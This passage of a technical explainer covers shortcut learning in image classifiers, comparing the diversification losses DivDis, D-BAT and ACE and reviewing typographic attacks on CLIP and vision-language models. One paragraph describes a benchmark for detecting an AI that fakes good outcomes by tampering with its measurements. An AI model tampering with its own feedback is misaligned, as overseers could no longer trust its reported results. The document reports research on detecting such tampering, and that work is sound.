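This measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. It is zero when the heads are independent. If each head answers "happy" half the time, it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, both when the heads always agree and when they always disagree. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) The full loss is

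Σ L(head i) + λ₁ Σ I(head i, head j) + λ₂ Σ D(head i)

L is the usual loss on the labelled images, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer chooses. The last term, D, measures how far a head's overall proportions of "happy" and "sad" predictions are from the proportions the developer expects. Without D, a head could predict "happy" for every target image, since a constant prediction has no mutual information with anything.

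Lee and colleagues trained the heads to give independent answers rather than opposite ones, because two heads that always disagree rely on the same cue. For example, a head that answers "sad" whenever the word is "HAPPY" is still using the word.

D-BAT, or "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training", does reward disagreement on every target image. It uses separate networks instead of heads on a shared backbone. Pagliardini and colleagues train one network in the ordinary way, then train another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with it. If the networks give "happy" probabilities of p₁ and p₂ for a target image, the penalty is

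A = −ln [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks give different answers when each samples its answer from its own predicted probabilities. The second network minimises its loss on the labels plus α times this penalty. Training both networks at once was unstable.

ACE, the "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", rewards disagreement on only some of the images. The developer first assumes a minimum mix rate. At each training step, the computer lists the k target images for which "happy" from one head and "sad" from the other is most probable, and makes a similar list for the opposite pair of answers. It then treats these answers as labels:

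average over one list of [−ln p₁ − ln(1 − p₂)] + average over the other list of [−ln(1 − p₁) − ln p₂]

Images outside the lists add nothing to this loss. The heads start from different random parameters, so they already disagree slightly about some images, and training strengthens that disagreement. The assumed mix rate usually starts at zero and rises during training, so the lists gradually get longer.

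Daniels and colleagues describe the method as "patent pending". Aligned AI partly funded their paper and employs two of its authors, Armstrong and Gorman, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

### Testing the losses on 1,000 faces

A good loss should be as low as possible when the heads have learned the right pair of rules. Suppose a developer has 1,000 unlabelled faces with a mix rate of 10%. If half the faces smile, half the words read "HAPPY", and the two kinds of conflict image are equally common, there are 450 of each kind of aligned image and 50 of each kind of conflict image. Suppose also that one head follows the word perfectly and the other follows the expression perfectly.

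The mutual information between these heads is

I = 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.37 nats

DivDis therefore penalises the correct pair by more than half the maximum. To be independent, the heads would have to disagree on 500 images. Only 100 are conflict images, so the other 400 disagreements would have to be on aligned images, and one head would be wrong each time.

D-BAT penalises the correct pair of networks for agreeing on 900 images. If both networks are 99% confident, the penalty is 3.92 for each of these images and 0.02 for each conflict image.

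How much damage this does depends on α. Suppose the aligned target images look just like the labelled ones, the first network is certain of its answers, and both losses are averages. On aligned images, the second network then minimises

−ln p − 0.9α ln(1 − p)

where p is its probability for the correct label. The minimum is at p = 1/(1 + 0.9α). When α is 1, the network is only 53% confident in the correct label, but when α is 0.01 it is 99% confident. A small α still has an effect on conflict images, where no label opposes the penalty. This may be why D-BAT works best with small weights, between 0.0001 and 0.01 according to Daniels and colleagues.

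ACE handles this example well if the developer assumes a mix rate of 10%. Each list then has 50 places, and the correct heads fill it with the 50 conflict images of its kind. The loss falls to zero as the heads' predictions become certain. If the developer assumes 50%, each list has 250 places, and the lists include 400 aligned images in total.

The table repeats the calculation for other mix rates. In every column, zero means that the loss does not penalise the correct pair once it is fully confident.

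| True mix rate | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: images penalised for agreement | ACE assuming 10%: aligned images on the lists | ACE assuming 50%: aligned images on the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 900 | 0 | 400 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 750 | 0 | 250 |
| 50% | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daniels and colleagues proved three propositions that generalise this pattern. They call a loss proper if the correct rules give it its lowest possible value. For two rules:

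- DivDis is proper only if the mix rate equals P(word "HAPPY") × P(not smiling) + P(word "SAD") × P(smiling).
- D-BAT is proper only if the mix rate is 100%.
- ACE is proper only if the assumed rate for each kind of conflict image is no higher than the true rate.

The required rate for DivDis is 50% whenever at least one cue is evenly split, but it can be much lower otherwise. For example, it is 18% if 90% of the faces smile and 90% of the words read "HAPPY".

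A proper loss can still lead to the wrong rules. Ordinary training with two heads is proper too, because the correct pair fits all the labels, but two copies of the word rule also fit them. Likewise, ACE's loss in the example is zero for any two heads that confidently disagree on 50 images in each direction, regardless of which images they are.

The proof for ACE also does not account for training in small batches. In the image experiments, a batch had 64 target images, so an assumed mix rate of 10% gives each list three places. If the true rate is also 10%, about 37% of batches contain fewer than three conflict images of a given kind, and aligned images fill the empty places. A developer would therefore do better to assume a rate somewhat below the expected one.

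Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, reached similar conclusions about DivDis and D-BAT. They used points in a square, where either a horizontal or a vertical line could separate the labels. The first classifier used the horizontal line, which was the shortcut, and each method then trained a second classifier. A version of DivDis that trains one classifier at a time found the vertical line at a mix rate of 50%, but a diagonal at 100%. D-BAT found the vertical line at 100%, but at 50% it reversed the shortcut's predictions and so misclassified the labelled points.

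### Choosing a head

After training, the developer must find out which head uses the intended rule. The most useful target images to label are those on which the heads disagree most. DivDis ranks the images by the total difference between the heads' predictions, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. The default is 16 labels, but one was enough on the stacked digits and vehicles.

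A developer can also label target images at random, which allows the labelling to happen before training. This is less efficient because most of the labels may go to aligned images. Lee and colleagues proved that the following number of random labels is enough:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

Here N is the number of heads, δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two perfect heads at a mix rate of 10%, Δ is 0.1, and limiting the chance of picking the wrong head to 5% requires 877 labels. At a mix rate of 50%, it requires 36.

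The formula is very conservative in this case. If both heads follow their rules perfectly, one labelled conflict image is enough to choose between them. At a mix rate of 10%, a random sample of 29 images has a 95% chance of including at least one conflict image.

The developer can choose only from the heads available, and none of them may have learned the intended rule. Suppose one head follows the word and the other answers "happy" only if both the face and the word are happy. They disagree only on sad faces marked "HAPPY", where the second head is right, so the developer would choose it. The developer would not notice that it is wrong on smiling faces marked "SAD", because both heads make that mistake. It would be safer to check the chosen head on both kinds of conflict image.

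Choosing a head sometimes requires no target labels. Lee and colleagues made heatmaps for the two heads trained on stacked images. The heatmaps highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. A person who knows that the vehicle matters can choose the second head by looking at the heatmaps for a labelled source image. This should also work for a word and a mouth, which lie in different parts of the picture, but not for two cues that overlap, such as the shape and colour of one object.

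The structure of a task can also identify the right head, as in an experiment related to Armstrong's original worry about an AI that manipulates its own feedback. Daniels and colleagues trained language models to distinguish outcomes that were really good from ones that an AI had faked by tampering with the measurements. Tampering can make a bad outcome look good, but in this benchmark it never occurs when the outcome is good. The right head is therefore the one that answers "no" when the heads disagree. On one of two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing detector. On the other, it beat simpler methods but not that detector, which, unlike ACE, had access to the possibly false measurements.

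### Results for DivDis and D-BAT

DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training. It still reached 77.5% without the term that controls the proportion of each answer, so most of the gain came from training the heads to disagree. DivDis needed few target labels, and with only four it outperformed last-layer retraining with 128.

However, the conditions suited DivDis. Its loss works best when the mix rate in the target images is close to 50%, as it is in the standard versions of these datasets.

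On CelebA, DivDis beat the other methods on three of the four completely correlated tasks that Lee and colleagues built. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Label | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Better of Group DRO and Just Train Twice | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
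| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |

On the ordinary CelebA hair colour task, DivDis reached only 55.0%, with or without group labels for tuning. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% with group labels and 40.6% without them. Neither result without group labels is good enough to rely on.

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a shortcut that arose by accident, the presence of a chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs. For patients without a drain, the AUC was 0.717 with ordinary training and 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it barely changed. The improvement is small, and it was helped by choosing the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires someone to have recorded the drains.

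DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on microscope images of tumours from hospitals absent from the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method. No one had identified a particular shortcut in these images, so the gain doesn't show which cues the heads used.

D-BAT raised accuracy on three tasks where the spurious cue was completely correlated with the label, even though its loss is not ideally suited to target images in which the cues combine freely. The table also shows results for unlabelled images containing different digits or objects from those in the test images.

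| Intended cue and shortcut | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, different digits or objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape, colour | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Clothing, digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicle, digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

In the vehicle task, the different objects included frogs and cats but no cars or trucks. The second network could still learn not to rely on the digit, but these pictures gave it little help in finding the difference between a car and a truck. Unlabelled images that merely break the shortcut are therefore less useful than ones that also show the objects of interest. (For the digits, the change also altered the classification task, so the two D-BAT scores in that row are not directly comparable.)

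### Results for ACE

Aligned AI's 2022 score on HappyFaces was 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. If its classifiers made no mistakes on aligned images, they got about 85% of conflict images right. A classifier that always followed the word would average 50% across the two kinds of image.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six other datasets with complete correlations: a set of points in a plane, two sets of stacked pictures, and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They varied the mix rate of the target data from 10% to 100% and trained each configuration three times. They averaged accuracy over both rules because the aim was to learn both.

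The results broadly match the propositions. ACE with an assumed mix rate of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, but it did worse as the true rate rose. With an assumed rate of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. So a low assumed rate doesn't penalise the correct rules, but it makes poor use of target data with many conflict images.

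The comparison may favour ACE somewhat. The researchers chose settings by the combined loss on held-out source and target images, which is realistic because it needs no target labels. For ACE, this loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. It is a worse guide for DivDis and D-BAT, whose losses are lowest for the wrong rules at most mix rates. ACE also needed a choice between separate lists for the two kinds of conflict image and one combined list. Separate lists worked much better on balanced datasets, and the combined list worked much better on unbalanced ones.

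On ordinary Waterbirds, where a few labelled images break the correlation, ACE assuming 50% did best.

| | Average accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE assuming 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE assuming 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

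ACE's clearest advantage is on backgrounds, where it learned a good second rule without any labels for it. On birds, its lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs. When Daniels and colleagues gave one head background labels, ACE's worst-group accuracy on birds rose to 75.6%. Group DRO had reached 91.4% on this dataset with group labels, though in a different setup. When someone has recorded the exceptions in the labelled data, reweighting is probably the better choice.

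The developer still has to guess the mix rate. ACE's validation loss should stay about the same as the assumed rate rises, and increase once the assumed rate exceeds the true one. A developer could train versions with different assumed rates and pick the highest rate before the loss increases. The signal was very strong on stacked pictures and moderately strong on Waterbirds and CelebA. But the researchers chose the cut-off with knowledge of the true mix rate and the test results, so they had not yet shown that the cut-off would work on a new dataset.

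### Unlabelled images without conflicts

If the unlabelled images are all aligned, the correct rules agree on every image. All three losses then push the heads away from the correct pair of rules. The developer can prevent this in ACE by setting its assumed mix rate to zero, which turns ACE back into ordinary training.

Benoit and colleagues measured the effect on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as a complete shortcut. The table shows average accuracy.

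| Mix rate of the unlabelled images | D-BAT | DivDis, one classifier at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |

Each method did best at the mix rate the theory predicts, but results at 50% and 100% differed by only about one or two points. Performance fell much more when there were no conflict images. On stacked digits and vehicles, the methods were more sensitive to the mix rate and lost up to 30 points away from their best rate. Adjusting the weight of the disagreement loss did not make up for this drop.

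Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) show in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* how much conflict images matter to a different method, co-training. They trained two networks to classify gender in CelebA, using only blond women and non-blond men as labelled images. One network received only the edges in each picture, which carry little information about hair colour. The other, a BagNet, received only small patches and relied heavily on hair colour. Each network's most confident predictions on unlabelled images were then used as labels, and both networks trained on the combined labels.

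Co-training raised the BagNet's accuracy from 69.4% to 91.4% when gender and hair colour were independent in the unlabelled images, but only to 76.5% when those images, too, were all of blond women and non-blond men. Accuracy still improved in the second case because the edge network made mistakes that did not follow hair colour, which made hair colour a less reliable cue for the BagNet.

Conflict images can also lower accuracy, as they did when the BagNet trained only on its own labels. Its accuracy fell to 64.9% because it labelled the conflict images by hair colour and then trained on those incorrect labels.

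Co-training does not need a disagreement loss, but the developer has to know enough about the shortcut to hide it from one of the networks. Giving one network only edges would not help with HappyFaces, because the printed letters would still be legible.

### The importance of the backbone

A disagreement loss can lead a head to the expression only if the network can learn expressions from the available images. Benoit and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-CC by varying the architecture and the pretraining. All the pretraining used ImageNet, with or without its labels. The table shows selected worst-group accuracies, for the better head in DivDis and the second network in D-BAT.

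| Network | Pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer | With labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer | Without labels (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| Vision transformer | Without labels (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

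Without pretraining, even the better DivDis head scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported therefore depends on a network that could already recognise many objects. A network's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how well it would do on this task. Benoit and colleagues' best DivDis result was below 82.4%, perhaps because they used a different copy of the dataset and turned off random changes to the training images.

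The best architecture can also depend on the unlabelled images. One experiment with D-BAT kept the labelled data fixed and changed the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet-18 only 56.7%. With another, they scored 55.4% and 77.0%. The researchers built the sets to produce this reversal, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not that it is typical.

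Adding more heads did not compensate for a poor backbone. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% as the number of networks rose from two to five, and DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few. Theory gives even more reason to doubt that extra heads help. Benoit and colleagues proved that with 1,024 target images, for example, there can be 2,047 rules such that any two agree on at most half the images and none is better than guessing.

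More heads can help when the data contain more than two cues. In a collage task, each image had four parts, each of which predicted the label perfectly. DivDis with four heads reached accuracies of 99.4% for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for vehicles, where guessing gives 50%. With two heads, accuracy was lower on all four cues. Vehicles, the hardest cue, were barely learned even though their part of the image was as large as the others.

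### Disagreement about irrelevant features

Heads can also satisfy a disagreement loss without learning the intended rule. Suppose some people in the target photographs wear hats, and nobody in the labelled ones does. One head could follow the word, and the other could do the same but reverse its answer for anyone in a hat. Both would fit every label. If hats were common enough, the ACE loss would be zero even though neither head had learned anything about expressions.

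Daniels and colleagues call this a basic limitation of their method. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a similar problem for D-BAT, which fails if a network can tell labelled images from unlabelled ones more easily than it can learn another cue. This is a concern in practice because target images from a new hospital or country differ from the source images in many ways, and a different camera alone might be enough to cause the failure. It may help to choose target images that differ from the source images as little as possible except in their combination of cues.

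A label for a conflict image can reveal such a failure. If the intended rule is based on expressions, the word head will get the conflict images wrong, and so will the hat head unless the person is wearing a hat. The developer would then know that neither head was suitable, but would still have no head that used the intended rule.

The suggestion to cluster the HappyFaces images assumes that they form clear groups, and ACE relies on a weaker form of the same assumption. ACE trains its heads to give confident answers, which tends to place the boundary between "happy" and "sad" where there are few images. This works if the human concepts also have gaps between them. The points in a plane that Daniels and colleagues used formed four tight clusters. Unlike clustering, which forms groups without using the labels, ACE requires every head to fit them, but the hat example shows that this is not always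 enough.

Other methods look for different rules without any separate target data. Damien Teney and colleagues train many classifiers on the labelled images and discourage them from being sensitive to the same parts of the input. On the collages, 16 separate classifiers trained this way reached 58.4% on the vehicle rule, slightly better than DivDis. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, their version of Teney's method found only the digits. Daniels and colleagues group two later methods, Chroma-VAE (2022) and a "feature sieve" (2023), with those that need no target data.

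A developer who avoids target data doesn't need to find conflict images, which separate the word from the expression, but loses the information those images give about which differences matter. The developer may then need many more classifiers to find the one based on expressions.

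## Whether models pretrained on captioned images avoid the problem

A developer who wants to detect moods could skip the HappyFaces labels and use a pretrained vision-language model to check whether the person in a photograph is smiling. These models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, and users can describe in words what to detect. Whether this avoids the shortcut depends on what the model learned from the captions and on whether the developer then trains it on the ambiguous labels.

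### How CLIP learns and classifies

OpenAI announced the best-known model of this kind, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), in 2021. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, report that it was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. The similarity s between two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

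Each training step uses a batch of N pairs. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss is

−(1/N) Σ ln [ e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

plus a matching term in which each caption has to pick out its image. The number τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The loss falls as each image becomes more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

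To classify a picture, a developer writes out the possible answers, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and CLIP picks the one most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

There are two reasons to expect better results on HappyFaces. Pictures from the web show words and faces in many combinations, so the training data probably include plenty of conflict images. The written answers can also specify whether to classify the word or the face, which the HappyFaces labels leave open. "A smiling face" and "an unsmiling face" are much clearer than "happy" and "sad", which could refer to either.

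CLIP's image backbone produces the same numbers for a given image whatever candidate answers the developer writes. If those numbers mostly reflect a word printed in the image, clearer answers will not help much.

### Captions that repeat the text in the image

Suppose a batch contains book covers, each captioned with the book's title. A network that can read the printed titles will match every pair without recognising anything in the cover pictures. The printed title is a cue for the caption, just as "HAPPY" is a cue for the label.

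Two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI reported that written words could mislead it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a unit in the network that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating it. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that such attacks worked on both zero-shot classification and linear classifiers trained on CLIP's output.

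These mistakes were partly due to the choice of answers. CLIP can only rank the answers it receives, and neither "apple" nor "iPod" fully describes an apple with a note on it. Early users found that more descriptive answers made the mistakes less common.

Lin and colleagues looked for the cause in LAION-2B, a version of LAION with about two billion images. Text-reading software found writing in 55% of the images. In a third of all the images, at least one written word also appeared in the caption.

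LAION's filtering probably made this worse. It used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. When Lin and colleagues erased the text from images that contained it, the average similarity to the caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297, while erasing random areas lowered it only to 0.326. A filter based on CLIP is therefore more likely to keep pairs whose captions copy the text in the image.

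The researchers then trained new CLIP models on sets of three million pairs and tested their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 image backbone.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 20.4% |
| No writing in the image | 22.8% |
| Writing in the image, but no word shared with the caption | 19.3% |
| At least 30% of the caption's words in the image | 3.1% |
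| All of the caption's words in the image | 1.2% |

Text in the images did little harm when the captions did not repeat it. When every word of every caption was visible in the image, the model learned to read but hardly learned to recognise objects. This roughly resembles training on a complete correlation, but captions copied from posters and book covers may also contain less information about the objects in ImageNet, so the model probably had less to learn from.

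Removing all writing from the training data also has a drawback. In the same study, another model, BLIP, answered 19.1% of questions about text in images correctly after training on images with writing, compared with 15.4% after training on random images. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 71.1% to 68.9%, a loss that a developer who wants to extract text would accept.

### How newer models handle misleading labels

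In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word. Their 1,162 pictures cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. For comparison, they made copies with the writing painted over in the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

Across 99 CLIP-type models, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The tests also covered large vision-language models, which connect an image backbone to a language model and answer questions in words. The table shows a selection.

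| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's CLIP chose the written word about two thirds of the time. The LLaVA models use the same CLIP design as their image backbone, yet the larger one was right on 85% of the pictures. The backbone's output therefore seems to keep a lot of information about the object, and a stronger language model can make better use of it. But when the researchers replaced LLaVA's backbone with one that had resisted the notes better on its own, robustness did not clearly improve, and overall performance fell.

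The training data also mattered. One CLIP design scored 88.7% on the pictures with visible writing after training on an unfiltered collection, but only 71.2% after training on a subset filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. This is consistent with the concern about filtering, but the lower score could also be because models trained on filtered data are better at reading.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that the backbone retains information about the object. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, they added text at known positions in 1,280 images and measured which attention heads responded mainly to it. Attention heads are the parts of a vision transformer that decide which patches of an image to combine, and are unrelated to the output heads that make predictions. The researchers then stopped the heads that responded mainly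 to text from passing information from the patches to CLIP's summary of the image.

Switching off these attention heads raised the average accuracy of five CLIP models from 55.1% to 71.7% on one set of photographs with misleading words, with no further training. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by less than one point. For HappyFaces, a developer could perhaps leave the heads on to classify the word and switch them off to classify the expression, but the study did not include this test.

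Switching off the text-reading parts helped large vision-language models much less. Versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 correctly answered between 44% and 70% of questions about pictures with misleading text, and the change added at most 1.7 percentage points.

### Telling a model which cue to use

A person can tell a large vision-language model to ignore the writing, but the instruction helps only if the model can still detect the other cue. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 images in which two phrases overlap letter by letter. Thin, sharp lines form one phrase and soft shading forms the other. People read the sharp phrase correctly in 99.7% of the images and the soft one in 96.3%.

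The test covered six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Most read the sharp phrase about as well as people did, but none read the soft phrase in more than 1% of the images. This was true even when the prompt explained how the images worked and told the model to ignore the sharp lines. With that prompt, some models reported a second phrase much more often, but it usually had nothing to do with the real one.

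Shrinking the images until the sharp lines disappeared let the models read the soft phrase in 94% to 100% of them. So the models could use the weaker cue, but not while the stronger one was present. The test puts two pieces of text in the same place, and separating them is harder than separating a word from a mouth. The result therefore shows a limit of prompting but doesn't predict failure on HappyFaces.

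CLIP's image backbone never receives the prompt. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) avoids this limitation by using a backbone whose output depends on a written instruction. When ImageNet pictures had the name of a different category written on them, the instruction could make the output represent either the picture or the text. An instruction to ignore the text made the backbone more robust to typographic attacks.

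### Shortcuts without written words

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts other than printed text by starting from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain, and it picked out 1,717, of which human reviewers accepted 194.

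For each accepted question, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. For example, if an umbrella had led GPT-4o to call a sunny day rainy, they generated sunny scenes with and without umbrellas. They kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 percentage points.

This left 124 types of spurious correlation. For each type, SpuriVerse contains the original question and the ten generated pictures with the misleading cue, 1,364 questions in all. The most common types involved a visually dominant object or objects that usually appear together, such as ski poles and skiing.

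Some of the 124 may have qualified by chance. Each group had only ten pictures, so a model that is right 60% of the time with or without the cue would still show a drop of at least 30 points about one time in eight, and the researchers gave each question three chances to qualify.

Fifteen models scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the original questions, where guessing would score 40.7%. These scores exaggerate the problem because the researchers selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models often make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. The models scored between 23.4% and 51.5% on them, compared with 64.0% to 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

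Warning the models about misleading cues improved their accuracy, but it remained low. Prompting GPT-4o to list possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 37.9% to 51.6%.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, training them further on a smaller dataset, and tested them on types of correlation that were absent from that dataset.

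| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 11B, original SpuriVerse questions | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original SpuriVerse questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original SpuriVerse questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
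| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on the generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unfamiliar correlations. The researchers suggest that the models learned a general ability to ignore a dominant cue. But the obvious answer was always wrong in those pictures, so a model could also have learned to avoid obvious answers. That would explain why both models lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions recovered about half of the loss. Each test used only about 25 original questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

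### Finding associations that nobody suspected

SpuriVerse needs questions with known answers. SPELUNKA, a tool described by Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, searches for associations without any labels. Its users choose a collection of images and a query, such as photographs of faces and the word "good". One model writes a caption for each image, and a language model turns the captions into a list of features, such as "smiling" or "black shirt". The vision-language model under examination then ranks the images by their similarity to the query. For each feature e, SPELUNKA calculates

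Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

A large positive value means the model associates the feature with the query. In a collection of face photographs, the model AIMv2 ranked smiling people disproportionately high for the query "good".

The captions contain mistakes, but the researchers proved that these need not reverse the result. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, the expected measurement is (α − β) times the true difference, so its sign is correct as long as α is larger than β. They assumed that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rate among the top-ranked images as in the whole collection. That might not be true if the captioner and the ranking model learned the same associations from similar web data.

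Parent and colleagues checked the tool in several ways:

- They turned half of a set of television pictures grey and asked CLIP for "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. After they removed the direction for "black-and-white" from the query's list of numbers, grey pictures appeared at about their normal rate.
- They repeated a search for "person" on a second collection of faces. Of 15 associations from the first collection that they could compare, 14 had the same direction in the second. The exception was a link between smiling and "person" in one CLIP model.
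- They used 16 features per query to predict which images CLIP would rank in the top 5%. The average AUC over six queries was 0.93, better than the four methods they adapted for comparison.
- On Waterbirds, the tool extracted features such as "water" and "forest" from the captions.

The grey pictures are the most convincing check because the researchers changed one property and then also removed its effect. The Waterbirds result shows that the captions mention backgrounds, but not that a model linked those backgrounds to birds. The AUC shows that the features help predict CLIP's ranking, but a feature can do that without being spurious. A person still has to decide which associations are a problem.

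### Naming the expression and fine-tuning on the labels

A strong vision-language model can probably name the expression on an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" if the question is clear. GPT-4o chose the object over the handwritten word in 97% of the sticky-note pictures, which set up a similar conflict. The original CLIP would be risky because it often chose the word. None of these studies used the HappyFaces images, so a developer should test a model on a few labelled conflict images before relying on it.

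A correct answer to that question does not show what the model would do after fine-tuning on the labelled HappyFaces photographs, where word and expression always agree. The SCAM, SpuriVerse and SPELUNKA studies did not test this, but related experiments suggest that the shortcut could return. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, without captions, still relied heavily on the background after fine-tuning on Waterbirds-CC. Stojnić and colleagues, who studied the traces cameras leave in images, trained CLIP-style models from scratch on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures. The more closely the camera settings matched the subject of the caption, the more they interfered with recognising the picture's content. SpuriVerse also shows that fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 generated pictures can greatly change which cues a model uses, although in that case it reduced reliance on the shortcut.

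In the worked two-cue example, a classifier that started with weight on the expression still ended up following the word. The table shows how long that takes if pretraining puts some weight on the expression and none on the word, and the developer then fine-tunes the classifier on aligned images with a step size of 0.1.

| Starting weight on the expression | Starting confidence on aligned images | Steps until the word decides |
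|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | about 8 |
| 3 | 95% | about 840 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 77,000 |

Fine-tuning might therefore do little harm to a model that already recognises smiles well, at least if the developer stops early. But developers usually fine-tune because a model isn't good enough, and they often add a new output head that hasn't learned to use either cue. That head would rely more on whichever cue the backbone represents more strongly, and in CLIP this may well be the word.

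A developer who does fine-tune could keep a copy of the original model and use both models to classify the expression in each unlabelled target image. A person could then label some of the images on which the two models disagree, as with the heads in DivDis.
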